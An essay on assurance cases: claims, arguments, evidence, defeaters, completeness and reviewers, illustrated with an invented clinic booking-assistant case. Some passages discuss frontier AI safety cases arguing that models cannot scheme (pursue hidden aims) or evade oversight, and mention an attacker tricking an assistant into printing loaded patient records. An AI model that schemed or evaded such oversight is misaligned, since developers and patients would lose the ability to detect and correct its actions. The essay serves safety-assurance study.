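# Completeness of assurance cases and the value of several reviewers

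## Assurance cases: claims, arguments, evidence and review

An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated context. Engineers call it a safety case when the property is safety, as it usually is, but they also write cases for security, reliability and other properties. The international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), defines an assurance case as an auditable artefact that gives a "convincing and sound argument for a claim" based on tangible evidence. "Sound" is used here as in logic, meaning that the conclusion must follow from the premises and the premises must be true.

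The older approach to assurance is to meet a list of objectives. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, contains 71 objectives for the most critical software, and a manufacturer shows that it has met them. Rushby (2015) points out in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that such lists don't explain why meeting the objectives would make the software safe enough, although the committee that wrote them presumably had reasons. In an assurance case, the manufacturer chooses its own evidence but must write down why that evidence is enough. Other people can then read the reasons and dispute them.

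### A small example

This example and its figures are invented. A clinic uses an AI assistant to book appointments. Patients reach version 3 of the assistant through a chat window on the clinic's website, and the clinic plans to keep this version until 30 June 2027. The supplier wants to show that, in this use and over this period, the assistant "does not disclose one patient's record to anyone not entitled to see it". Its engineers split the claim by the route a disclosure could take and attach one item of evidence to each.

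| Route | Sub-claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Reply text | The assistant's replies in the chat do not disclose a patient's record to anyone not entitled to see it. | Transcripts of 2,000 test chats in which testers tried to get hold of another patient's details. No reply contained any. |
| Calls to other software | The assistant's calls to other software, such as the clinic's calendar, do not disclose a patient's record to anyone not entitled to see it. | An engineer's review of the settings for these calls, which found that each call sends only the details of the patient whose appointment it concerns. |
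| Stored memory | What the assistant stores from one chat does not disclose a patient's record to anyone not entitled to see it in a later chat. | A test with 200 pairs of made-up patients who chatted one after the other. Nothing from the first chat of a pair turned up in the second. |

### The parts of a case

The vocabulary comes from Claims-Argument-Evidence (CAE), a notation that the British firm Adelard developed. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system or its surroundings. The top-level claim is the one the whole case is meant to establish.

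A top-level claim needs a context. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), a paper on checking cases by computer, gives "The train is safe" as an example of a claim. Nobody could check this claim without knowing which train it refers to, which line the train runs on and who operates it. The context includes the system's version and boundary, the environment, the users, the period, and the decision that somebody will base on the case. For the booking assistant, the context is version 3, the web chat, the clinic's patients and the date in June 2027, and the decision is whether the clinic lets patients use it.

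Broad claims are hard to test directly, so authors replace them with narrower ones. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, describe the movement down a case as one from vague statements towards statements that evidence can settle. Their example starts from the claim that an AI system gives no help to cyberattackers and ends, several levels lower, at a score on a particular set of hacking tasks. The narrower claims are sub-claims. The step that replaces one claim with several is a breakdown, or "decomposition" in the technical literature. CAE has only four other kinds of step:

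- substitution, which swaps a claim about one thing for a claim about a similar thing;
- concretion, which makes a loosely worded claim precise;
- calculation, which derives a value in the claim from other values;
- evidence incorporation, which joins a claim to the evidence for it.

Each step needs its own justification, which often includes a side-claim. In Rushby's aviation example, engineers argue that some element of an aircraft is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between the two. The argument works only if the aircraft has no other modes, and this condition is the side-claim. In the booking case, the side-claim is that the assistant can disclose a record only through its reply text, its calls to other software or its stored memory.

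If such a side-claim is included and true, a breakdown can be deductive, meaning that the top claim must be true if everything beneath it is. Many working cases instead use inductive steps, in which the sub-claims make the claim above them likely but don't guarantee it. In *Assurance 2.0*, a proposal for a stricter style of assurance case, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) want every step to be deductive in the end, because this gives reviewers a clear test to apply. They accept inductive steps while a system is still in development, and suggest that authors mark each one with a placeholder side-claim meaning "something missing here".

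Assumptions are claims that the authors take as true without arguing for them in the case. The booking case makes at least one assumption, that the clinic's own list of who may see which record is correct. Rushby shows that an assumption has the same logical role as a sub-claim, so the conclusion loses its support if either is false.

Evidence is a record of something that somebody observed, tested or analysed. To be worth much it has to be more likely if the claim is true than if the claim is false, and Bloomfield and Rushby borrow a measure of this from the philosophy of science. Write P(e|c) for the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e|not c) for the probability of seeing it if c is false. The weight of the evidence is then

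(P(e|c) − P(e|not c)) / (P(e|c) + P(e|not c)).

In the example of the 2,000 test chats, clean transcripts might have a probability of 0.95 if the sub-claim is true and 0.30 if it is false (these numbers are also invented). The weight is then 0.65 / 1.25, or 0.52. If a leaky assistant would have passed the tests just as easily, both probabilities are 0.95 and the weight is zero, however many transcripts the company produces. Bloomfield and Rushby do not generally recommend putting numbers on evidence in practice. They think asking the question in words, with answers such as low, medium or high, brings most of the benefit.

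The last part is the defeater, a stated reason to doubt a claim, an argument step or a piece of evidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a patient's screenshot of somebody else's appointment. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, for instance that the testers kept only some of their transcripts. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the transcripts might be genuine and complete but come from version 2 of the assistant. Authors and reviewers write each defeater into the case beside the part it challenges, and somebody then has to answer it.

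The other common notation, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), uses the terms "goals" for claims, "strategies" for argument steps and "solutions" for items of evidence. It also has separate symbols for context, assumptions and justifications. Rushby finds the two notations very similar, except that GSN puts more weight on the shape of the whole diagram and CAE puts more on the written justification of each step.

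### Where safety cases came from

The British nuclear industry began writing safety cases for its designs after the fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. These early cases were narratives that described a plant's design and explained the thinking behind it. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens gave the idea a wider basis by arguing that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it, and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods to industry.

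The offshore oil and gas industry was late to adopt safety cases. It still worked under an older system of permits in 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases, the industry adopted them, and within a decade its reportable accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75 per cent, according to Rushby. This is encouraging, but a before-and-after comparison does not separate the effect of safety cases from that of other changes over the same years.

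The explicit argument was a separate invention, prompted by the use of computers in reactors. In the late 1970s Britain was considering an American reactor design that gave computers more functions, including emergency shutdown. The engineers who worked on its safety case had no good way to fit computer systems into the narrative, so they added an argument to explain how the evidence met the safety goals. For years afterwards authors wrote these arguments as continuous prose, and readers had to annotate and cross-reference the text to follow them. CAE and GSN date from the 1990s and were meant to fix this. By 2015 Rushby could cite a review of safety cases in six industries, including defence and railways, and American rules that required a safety case for infusion pumps, which deliver drugs to hospital patients.

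AI developers began to take up safety cases in 2024. That year the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, made them a research programme. Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since written safety cases into their safety policies. The early documents were mostly templates and sketches. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that a case covering every risk of a frontier model over its whole life was not yet feasible, and limited theirs to cyberattacks.

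More recent examples use the full structure. A case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) concerns a coding agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.5, that writes software for a robot company. Its claim is that the probability of harm is below 1 in 40,000, and the argument has three legs: the agent lacks the ability to scheme (to pursue hidden aims that its developers did not intend), physical controls on the robot prevent harm from bad code, and human or automated oversight catches such code beforehand. According to a note on the side-claim, the figure of 1 in 40,000 still needs justification, and a future version of the case would probably drop the first leg.

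Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older assurance tradition, doubt that AI safety cases have borrowed enough from it. In aviation or nuclear power, they argue, engineers start the safety case with the design and update it until the system is retired, so the case can change what they build. Most AI cases begin when the model is finished and address only whether it is safe to release. This also matters for review, because a reviewer who first sees the argument shortly before release can object to it but has little chance to alter the system.

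### Who writes the case, who checks it and who relies on it

The people who build or operate a system normally write its assurance case, because they know the system best and hold most of the evidence. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, recommend that the organisation as a whole take responsibility and act as author. For the booking assistant, that organisation is the supplier.

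Internal challengers work for the same organisation and look for faults in the case before it is released. They can see confidential material and question the engineers directly. But they may share the engineers' habits, and Barrett and colleagues warn of blind spots that a team has come to regard as normal. Independent assessors come from outside, such as from a certification body, an audit firm or a university. They are usually limited by timing and access. Bloomfield and Rushby regard competent outside reviewers as a good defence against one-sided reasoning, but note that they are involved only occasionally, and mostly when the case is nearly finished.

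A regulator, a customer or a senior manager at the developer then has to act on the case. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Assurance Case Guidance* (2021), written by practitioners in the UK's Safety-Critical Systems Club, lists the decisions a case should inform, including whether to deploy or change a system, whether to collect more evidence and when to retire the system. In the example, the decision-maker is the clinic's director. She did not build the assistant and will probably not read 2,000 transcripts, so she depends on the authors to include what matters and on the reviewers to notice if they did not. The patients depend on the authors, the reviewers and the director, and the guidance lists members of the public whom a system affects among those with a stake in the case.

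The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) separates the roles of argument owner, author, reader and approver, although one person may fill several of them in a small project. The separation is useful because someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will tend to notice what supports that conclusion and overlook what doesn't (confirmation bias). For this reason, Rushby's largest worry about assurance cases is that too few people may review them. Many specialists examine an industry-wide standard before it takes effect, but a case for a single system may be read only by its developers and the regulator. He suggests that the best remedy "seems to be" scrutiny by many reviewers with different points of view. He is right to hedge, because whether extra reviewers find things the first one missed is an empirical question.

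The clinic's director is looking at a claim, three sub-claims and an item of evidence for each. Even if every line of the table is correct, the case could still lack something it needs. How would anyone know that nothing is missing, and would it help to have more people look?

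## What it means for a case to be complete

To judge whether anything is missing from the booking case, the clinic's director needs to know what it should contain. ISO/IEC/IEEE give a minimal answer, that a case is incomplete if it includes an "undeveloped argument", a placeholder for an argument that somebody still has to write. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) are stricter in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*. They call an argument completed when every branch ends in evidence, an assumption, an accepted risk or a reference to another completed case, and its authors have refuted every defeater except those they accept as residual risks.

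The booking case would do well on a check of this kind. It has no placeholders, every branch ends in evidence, and nobody has yet written a defeater into it. It might still leave out a whole route by which records can escape. Bloomfield and Rushby look for that sort of omission separately, when they ask whether the argument is valid. For someone who only wants to know whether anything is missing, it is simpler to put all the conditions together. A case is then complete if:

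1. its top-level claim states every aspect of the property and of the context in which the property has to hold;
2. each breakdown covers the whole of the claim above it;
3. every lowest claim has evidence, and a reason why that evidence supports it;
4. its authors have refuted every defeater they know of, or accepted it as a residual doubt after assessing the risk.

A case under construction will usually fail these conditions, and this does no harm. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) let developers ignore missing parts while they build a case, but call the same gaps "catastrophic" in a final evaluation.

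### Testing the booking case

The top-level claim is about disclosing a patient's record, and it needs a definition of "record" before anyone can say whether the rest of the case covers it. Suppose a man types his neighbour's name into the chat and the assistant replies that she already has an appointment on Tuesday. This tells him that she is a patient, even though it contains nothing from her medical notes. If the testers looked only for addresses and diagnoses, their clean transcripts support only a narrower claim than the one the director probably has in mind.

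The breakdown has a clearer fault. Its side-claim allows for only three routes, but suppose the supplier keeps transcripts of real chats to help it fix problems, and its support staff can read them. Staff who open a transcript could then see a patient's details. This is a fourth route, and the case has no sub-claim for it, because the sub-claim about memory covers only stored information that turns up in a later chat.

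Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an everyday example from a tutorial by Holloway. A teenager called Jon wants his friend Tim to drive him to a game, and Jon's father asks for an assurance case that Tim is a safe driver. The case has four sub-claims: Tim meets the legal requirements, has had no accidents, has a reputation for driving safely, and has nothing going on in his life that might make him drive worse than usual. Even if all four are true, the father can still wonder whether they are enough, and Bloomfield and Rushby would want data on how safely young men drive. The example shows why evidence for each sub-claim cannot justify breaking the main claim down into those sub-claims.

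Bloomfield and Rushby separate two claims about evidence that authors often treat as one. The first describes the evidence, such as "in 2,000 test chats, no reply contained another patient's details". The second states what the evidence is supposed to mean, here that the assistant's replies do not disclose records. Moving from the first to the second requires a reason, for instance that the testers used the tricks a real intruder would use and that the test system had the same settings as the live one. No row of the booking table gives such a reason, so all three sub-claims fail the third condition. Feakins and colleagues find the same fault, which is common, in a published template for frontier AI, where the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests on evidence with no argument connecting the two.

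The third condition is also stricter than Bloomfield and Rushby's rule, which lets a branch end in an assumption. The booking case, for example, assumes that the clinic's access list is accurate. Somebody could check the list against the clinic's files, which would turn the assumption into a claim with evidence. If nobody does, the case's writers should record the assumption as a doubt.

The booking table lists no defeaters, so the case meets the last condition, but only because nobody has challenged it. Suppose the clinic's IT manager asks whether the transcripts really come from version 3. The supplier can refute this doubt by producing the version number from the test log. The manager then points out that the clinic updates its access list once a week, so a parent who loses custody on a Monday might be able to see the child's record until the weekend. The supplier cannot remove that doubt,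 but it can estimate how often this would happen and how much harm it would do. The director can then accept the risk in writing or ask for daily updates.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an engineering equivalent. Engineers may design a system to tolerate two faults and have good evidence that two is enough for any expected mission, but a third fault remains possible. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a case's authors to accept this risk if they do so consciously and record the decision there. The condition for completeness covers only known defeaters, so a complete case can become incomplete when somebody thinks of a new objection.

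### What the top-level claim has to settle

A reviewer who starts at the top-level claim and works down will miss anything the claim itself leaves out. The CAE guidance therefore includes a short guide to top-level claims, which Bloomfield and Chozos wrote in 2020. Barrett and colleagues applied it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Their version has five items: the purpose of the case and the decision it supports, the property and the acceptable level of harm, the system, its environment, and the period of validity. Authors can put these in the wording of the claim or attach them as notes on its terms and scope, which CAE allows, as NASA's *Claim-Argument-Evidence Notation Arguments* explains.

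Without a stated decision, nobody can judge how much evidence is enough. Two thousand test chats might be enough for a trial with ten clinic staff but too few for opening the chat to every patient. The purpose also determines which risks belong in the case. The booking case covers only disclosure. If the director mistakes it for the whole safety case, she may never ask whether the assistant could offer a patient with chest pain an appointment nine days away. Barrett and colleagues recommend that reviewers find out what portion of all the risks a case is meant to cover and how it fits with any other cases for the same system.

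The property needs a threshold, because "does not disclose" means never, and no number of test chats can establish that. If the assistant disclosed a record in 1 of every 670 chats, and the chats were independent, testers would still have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing 2,000 clean chats in a row. At that rate, a clinic with 10,000 chats a year would have about 15 disclosures. The director might tolerate one a year, or none, but the authors can't know what they have to show until she chooses a number.

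Vague words cause the same trouble as missing numbers. Barrett and colleagues reviewed a case that did not define "severe harm", so they had to look for definitions elsewhere. New York's RAISE Act, as they summarise it, sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or a billion dollars of damage, from one incident. On the scale used by the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), severe harm begins at 101 deaths, thousands of casualties or billions of pounds in losses. An accident that killed 70 people and did little other damage would meet the RAISE Act's threshold but not the NPSA's.

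If the system has no clear boundary, the evidence and the claim may be about different things. An AI product usually consists of a language model plus instructions, memory, connections to other software and people who supervise it, so a test of the model alone leaves out the rest. Even "version 3" may not identify the system precisely, because the supplier may rent the language model from another company that later replaces it.

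The environment determines how much harm a fault can do. If the clinic's receptionists start using the booking assistant from staff accounts, which can open every record in the clinic, the tests no longer cover everything the assistant can reach, even though the software has not changed. A case that did not specify its users would still appear to cover the receptionists.

A case needs a period of validity because the system and its surroundings change while the case stays on file, but an end date alone is not enough. Barrett and colleagues also want authors to specify which events should prompt a new assessment, such as a model update or a wider deployment, and how information from daily use will get back into the case. If the clinic opened a second branch with its own calendar software in March 2027, the director should reopen the case then instead of waiting until 30 June.

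### Completeness, soundness and confidence

The booking argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion follows from its premises, because it includes the side-claim that there are only three routes. If that is true and nothing escapes by any of the three, nothing escapes. But the side-claim is false, because support staff can read transcripts, which are another route, so the argument is unsound. Without the side-claim, the argument would be invalid, because its premises could all be true while something escaped by the missing route.

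A sound argument can belong to an incomplete case, because its premises must be true but nobody needs to have shown that they are. Suppose the supplier stops keeping transcripts and the assistant has no other weakness, but nobody has run any tests. The argument would be sound, but with no evidence in the case, the director would have no grounds for believing it. A complete case can also contain a false claim. It might have evidence for every claim, a reason for each item and an answer to every known doubt, and one claim might still be false because the fault appears only in a kind of chat that no tester tried.

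Bloomfield and Rushby therefore ask for something stronger, which they call indefeasibility. A case's authors must have considered and countered objections so thoroughly that no credible doubt remains that could change the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby use this as the test for when developers and evaluators can stop work. The standard is demanding because it extends to objections that nobody has raised yet, while completeness as defined here covers only objections already raised.

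Two cases with the same claims and the same kinds of evidence can both be complete but deserve different degrees of confidence, for example if one rests on 200 tests and the other on 20,000. Bloomfield and Rushby do not think any single measure can express how much confidence a case deserves, and they calculate probabilities only for cases they have already judged sound. The booking case, with some invented numbers, shows why. Suppose a reviewer gives each of the three sub-claims a probability of 0.99 and treats them as independent. Their product, 0.97, is the probability that nothing escapes by the three routes on the list. It is the probability of the top-level claim only if there are no other routes. If there is also a one-in-five chance that support staff see a record in a transcript, the probability of the top-level claim drops to 0.78.

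Compliance with a standard is weaker evidence of completeness than it sounds. The earlier edition of the international standard, published in Britain as BSI (2011), set minimum requirements for the structure and contents of a case. It required a top-level claim, an argument, evidence and explicit assumptions, but set no requirements for their quality. Neither does the current edition. One sample claim in the current edition is that a safety panel considers all hazards to be appropriately managed. An author could build a well-structured case around that claim, with the panel's minutes as evidence, without telling the reader which hazards the panel had overlooked.

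A template has a similar limit, because it may cover everything its authors had in mind and omit whatever is new about the next product. Chowdhury (2021), in *Assurance Case Templates*, a doctoral thesis, proposes twelve criteria for judging a case. Five concern structure: syntax, traceability, robustness, understandability and efficiency. The other seven concern content:

- a convincing basis for the case;
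- the rigour of the argument;
- the quality of the hazard analysis (the search for ways in which the system could cause harm);
- the argument for completeness;
- the handling of repeated arguments;
- whether risks are as low as reasonably practicable;
- confidence.

Completeness has its own entry under content, separate from rigour and confidence. Chowdhury treats every criterion from both the developer's side and an outside reviewer's. This is especially sensible for completeness, because a developer may know of parts of the system that an outsider has never seen.

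The length of a case does not show whether it is complete. An appendix to the same thesis contains an assurance case of about eighteen pages for a coffee cup. Bloomfield and Rushby advise authors to keep the argument short by referring to work that specialists have documented elsewhere. For a hazard analysis, the case should include the list of hazards and evidence that a competent team drew it up by an accepted method. The details can stay in the team's report. A long case may be harder to check, since a missing sub-claim is easier to spot among five than among five hundred.

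### Claims that are too narrow

An author who cannot complete a case can always shrink the claim. The table shows what this would do to the booking case.

| Top-level claim | What the authors have to cover | What the director still would not know |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant does not disclose records to people not entitled to see them. | Every route | Nothing about disclosure, provided the claim has a threshold |
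| The assistant's replies do not disclose such records. | Replies | Whether records escape by other routes |
| The assistant's replies in English do not disclose such records. | Replies in English | The same, and what happens in other languages |
| No reply in the 2,000 test chats disclosed such a record. | The transcripts | What will happen in any real chat |

The last claim is almost certainly true, and one item of evidence completes the case for it. But the claim is no use to the director, because no patient will ever take part in those 2,000 chats.

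Narrowing is often less obvious than this. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, an introduction to the notation, includes the sample claim that all identified hazards are adequately managed in the hazard log. The word "identified" limits the claim to hazards the team has found, so a team that had found two could complete the case far more easily than one that had searched for a year and found two hundred. The claim is reasonable as a sub-claim, so long as another sub-claim covers how the team looked for hazards.

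A narrow claim is acceptable if the decision is no broader than the claims supporting it. Another of Adelard's sample claims, that a system is adequately safe during the shutdown phase of its operation, is fine if other claims cover the other phases or if the decision is only about shutdown. If the supplier can make its case only for English and without stored memory, the clinic can open the chat in English with the memory switched off, and the narrower case then supports what the director does.

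### Risks that are harmless until they combine

Suppose the supplier organises its case by cause instead of by route, with one team studying faults and another studying attacks. The fault team finds that when the clinic's calendar is slow, the assistant sometimes loads the previous patient's record into the current chat. Ordinary patients never notice, because the assistant only asks them to try again, so the team concludes that the fault alone discloses nothing. The attack team finds that an attacker can trick the assistant into printing everything it has loaded. In a chat that works normally, this is only the attacker's own record, so the team concludes that the attack alone discloses nothing either.

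Both conclusions are true and both have good evidence. An attacker who waits until the calendar is slow gets a stranger's medical record.

Each team's work is complete for the risk it was given, and the gap comes from how the risks were divided among the teams. Organisations with separate safety and security departments are especially prone to this gap. NPSA warns in its *security informed safety* guidance that a safety case is incomplete if it does not consider the impact of security. AI developers have a similar problem when they assess deliberate misuse by people separately from hidden aims in the model, since a malicious user and a misaligned model could do harm together.

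Authors can't fix this by arguing about every combination in turn, because three risks have 4 combinations of two or more, and ten risks have 1,013. Instead, they need either a side-claim that the risks do not make one another worse, or a list of the ones that do, with an argument for each. Barrett and colleagues list the absence of such interactions, along with completeness, among the things a side-claim may have to justify. In the example, a single question from one team to the other ("what does the assistant have loaded when the calendar is slow?") would have been enough to rule out a claim that the risks do not make one another worse.

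### How much of the life cycle should a case cover?

Safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about how long a period and how broad a purpose a safety case should cover. Two 2024 papers, by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues, shaped the usual approach to frontier AI. In the passages that Feakins and colleagues quote, both tie the safety case to deployment. Buhl and colleagues define it as an argument that a system is "safe enough to deploy in a given way". Clymer and colleagues focus on deployment decisions and say the case applies to a specific "deployment window".

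This scope has several advantages. Particular people decide at a particular time whether to deploy a model that already exists and that they can test. A claim limited to that decision can be precise about the system, the users and the period, which would be far harder for a claim covering everything from the first design meeting to the day the system is switched off. Authors also have some chance of completing the narrower case. This scope still leaves room for other cases. Clymer and colleagues thought that developers could adapt their framework to decisions about whether to continue training, and Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss the rest of the life cycle.

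Feakins and colleagues reply that no other safety-critical industry would accept a case built this way. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm. Tests, such as those for bird strikes, are one step among many. For an AI model, the earlier steps might include changing the training so that the model is less able to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Managers might also consider, before development starts, whether a new design would make the model's reasoning harder to read. Feakins and colleagues also object to separate cases for separate stages, because the stages affect one another. ISO/IEC/IEEE agree with them on timing, and recommend starting a case at the earliest stage of a system's life and maintaining it until the last.

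Some of this disagreement goes away once the claim is explicit. A case that a model is safe to deploy can be complete without covering accidents during training, if its authors openly exclude them and somebody else is responsible for them. Reinforcement learning, for example, is a stage of training in which a model may pick up habits such as acquiring resources. Barrett and colleagues say that a case for use inside the developer's own company should either declare that stage out of scope or explain why such habits are not a risk. The danger is that each case excludes what its authors find inconvenient and no other case covers it.

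The stronger part of the objection concerns evidence. How a developer built a system gives reason to expect it to behave well or badly after release, so it bears on the deployment claim however short the window is. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that an assurance case cannot create the reasons why a system is safe, which have to come from its design. Engineers can sometimes work out those reasons afterwards, but this may not be feasible for machine learning systems, which lack the kind of structure that would supply them. If so, a case that relies only on tests of the finished model may fail the third condition on its own narrow terms, because it gives no adequate reason why good behaviour in the tests should continue in use. For a booking assistant, the director might reasonably accept a large set of realistic tests and a low but non-zero rate of disclosure. It is much harder to see how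 tests alone could be enough where one failure might kill hundreds of people.

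## Showing that the sub-claims cover the whole claim

A missing sub-claim is harder for a reviewer to notice than missing evidence. Missing evidence leaves a claim with nothing under it, but nothing in a breakdown shows that a sub-claim was left out. A reviewer could have checked all the evidence in the booking case, even with ten times as many test chats, without learning that support staff can read transcripts.

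CAE, as Rushby describes it, lets authors break down a claim by component, property, environment or configuration, among other ways, and each kind of breakdown has its own conditions. These conditions came from practice, as Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, derived the standard CAE steps from the structure of real cases.

### The logic of a breakdown

Call the claim at the top of the step P, the sub-claims P1 to Pn and the side-claim W. Bloomfield and Rushby give the relationship as

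if W, then (if P1 and P2 and … and Pn, then P).

This is logically the same as

if W and P1 and P2 and … and Pn, then P.

W is therefore logically another sub-claim, as an assumption is. Authors keep it separate because, unlike the other sub-claims, it is about the list of sub-claims rather than the system.

W has to show that the sub-claims are exhaustive, so that no part of P falls outside all of them. It also has to show that the property carries over from the parts to the whole, taking into account how the parts affect one another. Whether it carries over depends heavily on the property, as Rushby (2020) shows in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases*. Engineers might show that a program never raises a run-time exception (an error that interrupts it) by showing this for each of its components, but they can't show that an aeroplane is safe by showing that its wheels, rudder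 and wings are each safe. In another of his examples, a system must respond within 10 milliseconds, and its three subsystems take at most 3, 4 and 2 milliseconds. These add up to 9, so W has to include a limit of 1 millisecond on the total time added by the connections between them.

An author can make any breakdown valid by choosing W to be "if all the sub-claims are true, P is true". This works even for the aeroplane, but it gives a reviewer nothing to check. A useful W describes the world. The booking case's claim that there are only three routes is useful because an engineer who knows about the transcripts can see that it is false.

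W often deserves more effort than any of the sub-claims. Rushby cites a theorem of probability logic by which the doubt about P is no greater than the sum of the doubts about the claims that together imply it. If a reviewer has a doubt of 1 per cent about each of the three booking sub-claims and 20 per cent about W, the doubt about P is at most 23 per cent. If the supplier does enough extra testing to halve the doubt about all three sub-claims, this limit falls to 21.5 per cent, whereas halving the doubt about W lowers it to 13 per cent.

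W matters even more when only one of the sub-claims has to be true. In the case examined in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind argues that a model needs both top human-level stealth and situational awareness (knowledge of its own circumstances) to cause severe harm by scheming, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. Showing that one is missing is enough only if no model without both abilities could cause severe harm in this way, and tests of Gemini cannot establish that. For this part, DeepMind relies on published research and its own analysis of how such harm could occur. The coding-agent case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* has a further side-claim, labelled an "assumption of sufficiency", that three listed components completely define situational awareness for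 the purpose of the case. The label helps reviewers see that this is a point to challenge.

### Dividing a claim by logic

An author who asserts W needs grounds for it, and the strongest grounds come from logic. Any disclosure by the booking assistant happens either through its replies or in some other way. This breakdown is exhaustive by its form, because "in some other way" covers everything else, so this part of W needs no evidence.

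The second half, "The assistant discloses no record in any way other than its replies", is nearly as broad as the original claim, and a tester would not know where to begin. Splitting off calls and memory narrows the remainder but doesn't eliminate it. Bloomfield and Rushby's "something missing here" placeholder is a similar remainder, since it marks a gap without filling it.

Authors can argue about a remainder if a single reason covers all of it. Suppose the engineers divide the clinic's records into those that the assistant's account can open and those that it can't. The access settings stop the assistant from fetching any record in the second group, so the engineers don't need to list the routes by which it might disclose one. They still have to deal with the first group, but they can make it small by limiting what the account can open.

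In some logical steps, the sub-claims cover the whole claim. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (Murphy et al., 2025) gives the example that if event a comes before c, and c comes before b, then a comes before b. In the clinic's software, if an identity check always comes before the assistant loads a record, and loading always comes before display, then the check always comes before display. Murphy et al. prove that their step holds for a mathematical model of a system's behaviour, so somebody still has to show that the real system behaves like the model.

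### Using a model of the system

Rushby thinks that a breakdown by component can rest on a definitive list, because engineers usually know what they have put into a system. In *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, McGeorge and Glomsrud (2024) propose a way to cover the connections between components too. They work for DNV, a Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment. In their method, each component has a contract that sets out what it assumes about its surroundings and what it guarantees if those assumptions hold. The booking assistant's memory, for instance, might guarantee to return only the notes for a given patient number, assuming that the person in the chat is that patient. Somebody then has to argue separately that the sign-in page makes this assumption true. In their example, a system with three components needs four arguments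 about the system and its components, and four about the connections.

This method can guarantee that the case covers everything in the model, but not that the model includes everything in the system. *PLACIDUS* (2024), a paper on assurance cases for families of related products, gives an example based on model checking, in which a program searches a model for behaviour that breaks a specification. The absence of violations is only one of the example's four sub-claims. The others are that the model represents the system, that the specification correctly expresses the property, and that the checking procedure is sound. The program will not find violations in a component that an engineer left out of the model. The most likely omissions are things that designers don't regard as part of the product, such as backups, log files and the people who read them.

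### Listing the hazards

Teams have no complete list of what can go wrong, so they use methods that prompt them to think of possibilities. In HAZOP (a hazard and operability study), which began in the chemical industry, a team goes through a design piece by piece and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than" to what each piece is meant to do. If the calendar is meant to return a patient's appointments, "other than" might lead somebody to ask what happens if it returns another patient's. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. For each control action, the analysts ask whether it could be dangerous to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. If the action is to withdraw a parent's access to a child's record, asking about timing leads to the problem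 of the weekly update.

Both methods finish only in the sense that the team runs out of questions. The answers depend on what the team members know and can imagine, and the questions depend on the drawing they started from. If a HAZOP team's drawing omits the log store, the team will never apply the guide word "other than" to it.

Rushby accepts that a team may overlook a hazard. He starts from the general principle that a system is safe if its engineers have eliminated or adequately controlled every hazard. W is then the claim that the team's list contains every hazard, and the evidence for W is the method the team chose, how diligently the team applied it and how well the method has worked in the past. These are good reasons to trust a list, but none of them proves that it is complete. Teams also sometimes do the work badly, and Rushby cites the Fukushima nuclear meltdown as a failure of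 hazard assessment. Experiments are needed to find out how similar two competent teams' lists would be.

GSN users often leave this side-claim unsupported. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's standard illustrates its symbol for an assumption with the statement "All credible hazards have been identified". The word "credible" makes the statement easier to satisfy, since a team can drop a hazard that it considers far-fetched. A template in the standard includes a separate argument that all the ways software may contribute to each hazard have been identified, but it only assumes that the list of hazards is right.

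### Relying on a standard or a precedent

An author may also justify a breakdown by pointing out that an accepted standard uses the same one. Such a standard can have a very good record. Rushby wrote in 2020 that no civil aircraft had suffered a catastrophic failure attributed to software that met the aviation guidelines at their strictest level. He thought this was still true after the Boeing 737 Max crashes because, as far as he knew, the plane's flight-control software had met its requirements. The requirements were wrong, but a different guideline covers those. A standard's good record therefore supports W only within the scope of that standard.

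Like templates, standards may not anticipate the hazards of new systems, as Rushby warned in 2015. An appointment-software checklist written before language models would probably have no item about a patient whose messages get the software to reveal someone else's details.

A standard is more useful as a source of questions. In a drone example, Bloomfield and Rushby first argue for safety on other grounds, then go through the objectives of a relevant standard and record each unmet objective in the case as a doubt. This can reveal gaps but can't show that the case is complete.

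### A better breakdown for the booking case

To repair the breakdown by route, the supplier could add support logs as a fourth route. But it would have the same reason for claiming there are only four routes as it had for claiming there were only three, which was that the engineers couldn't think of another.

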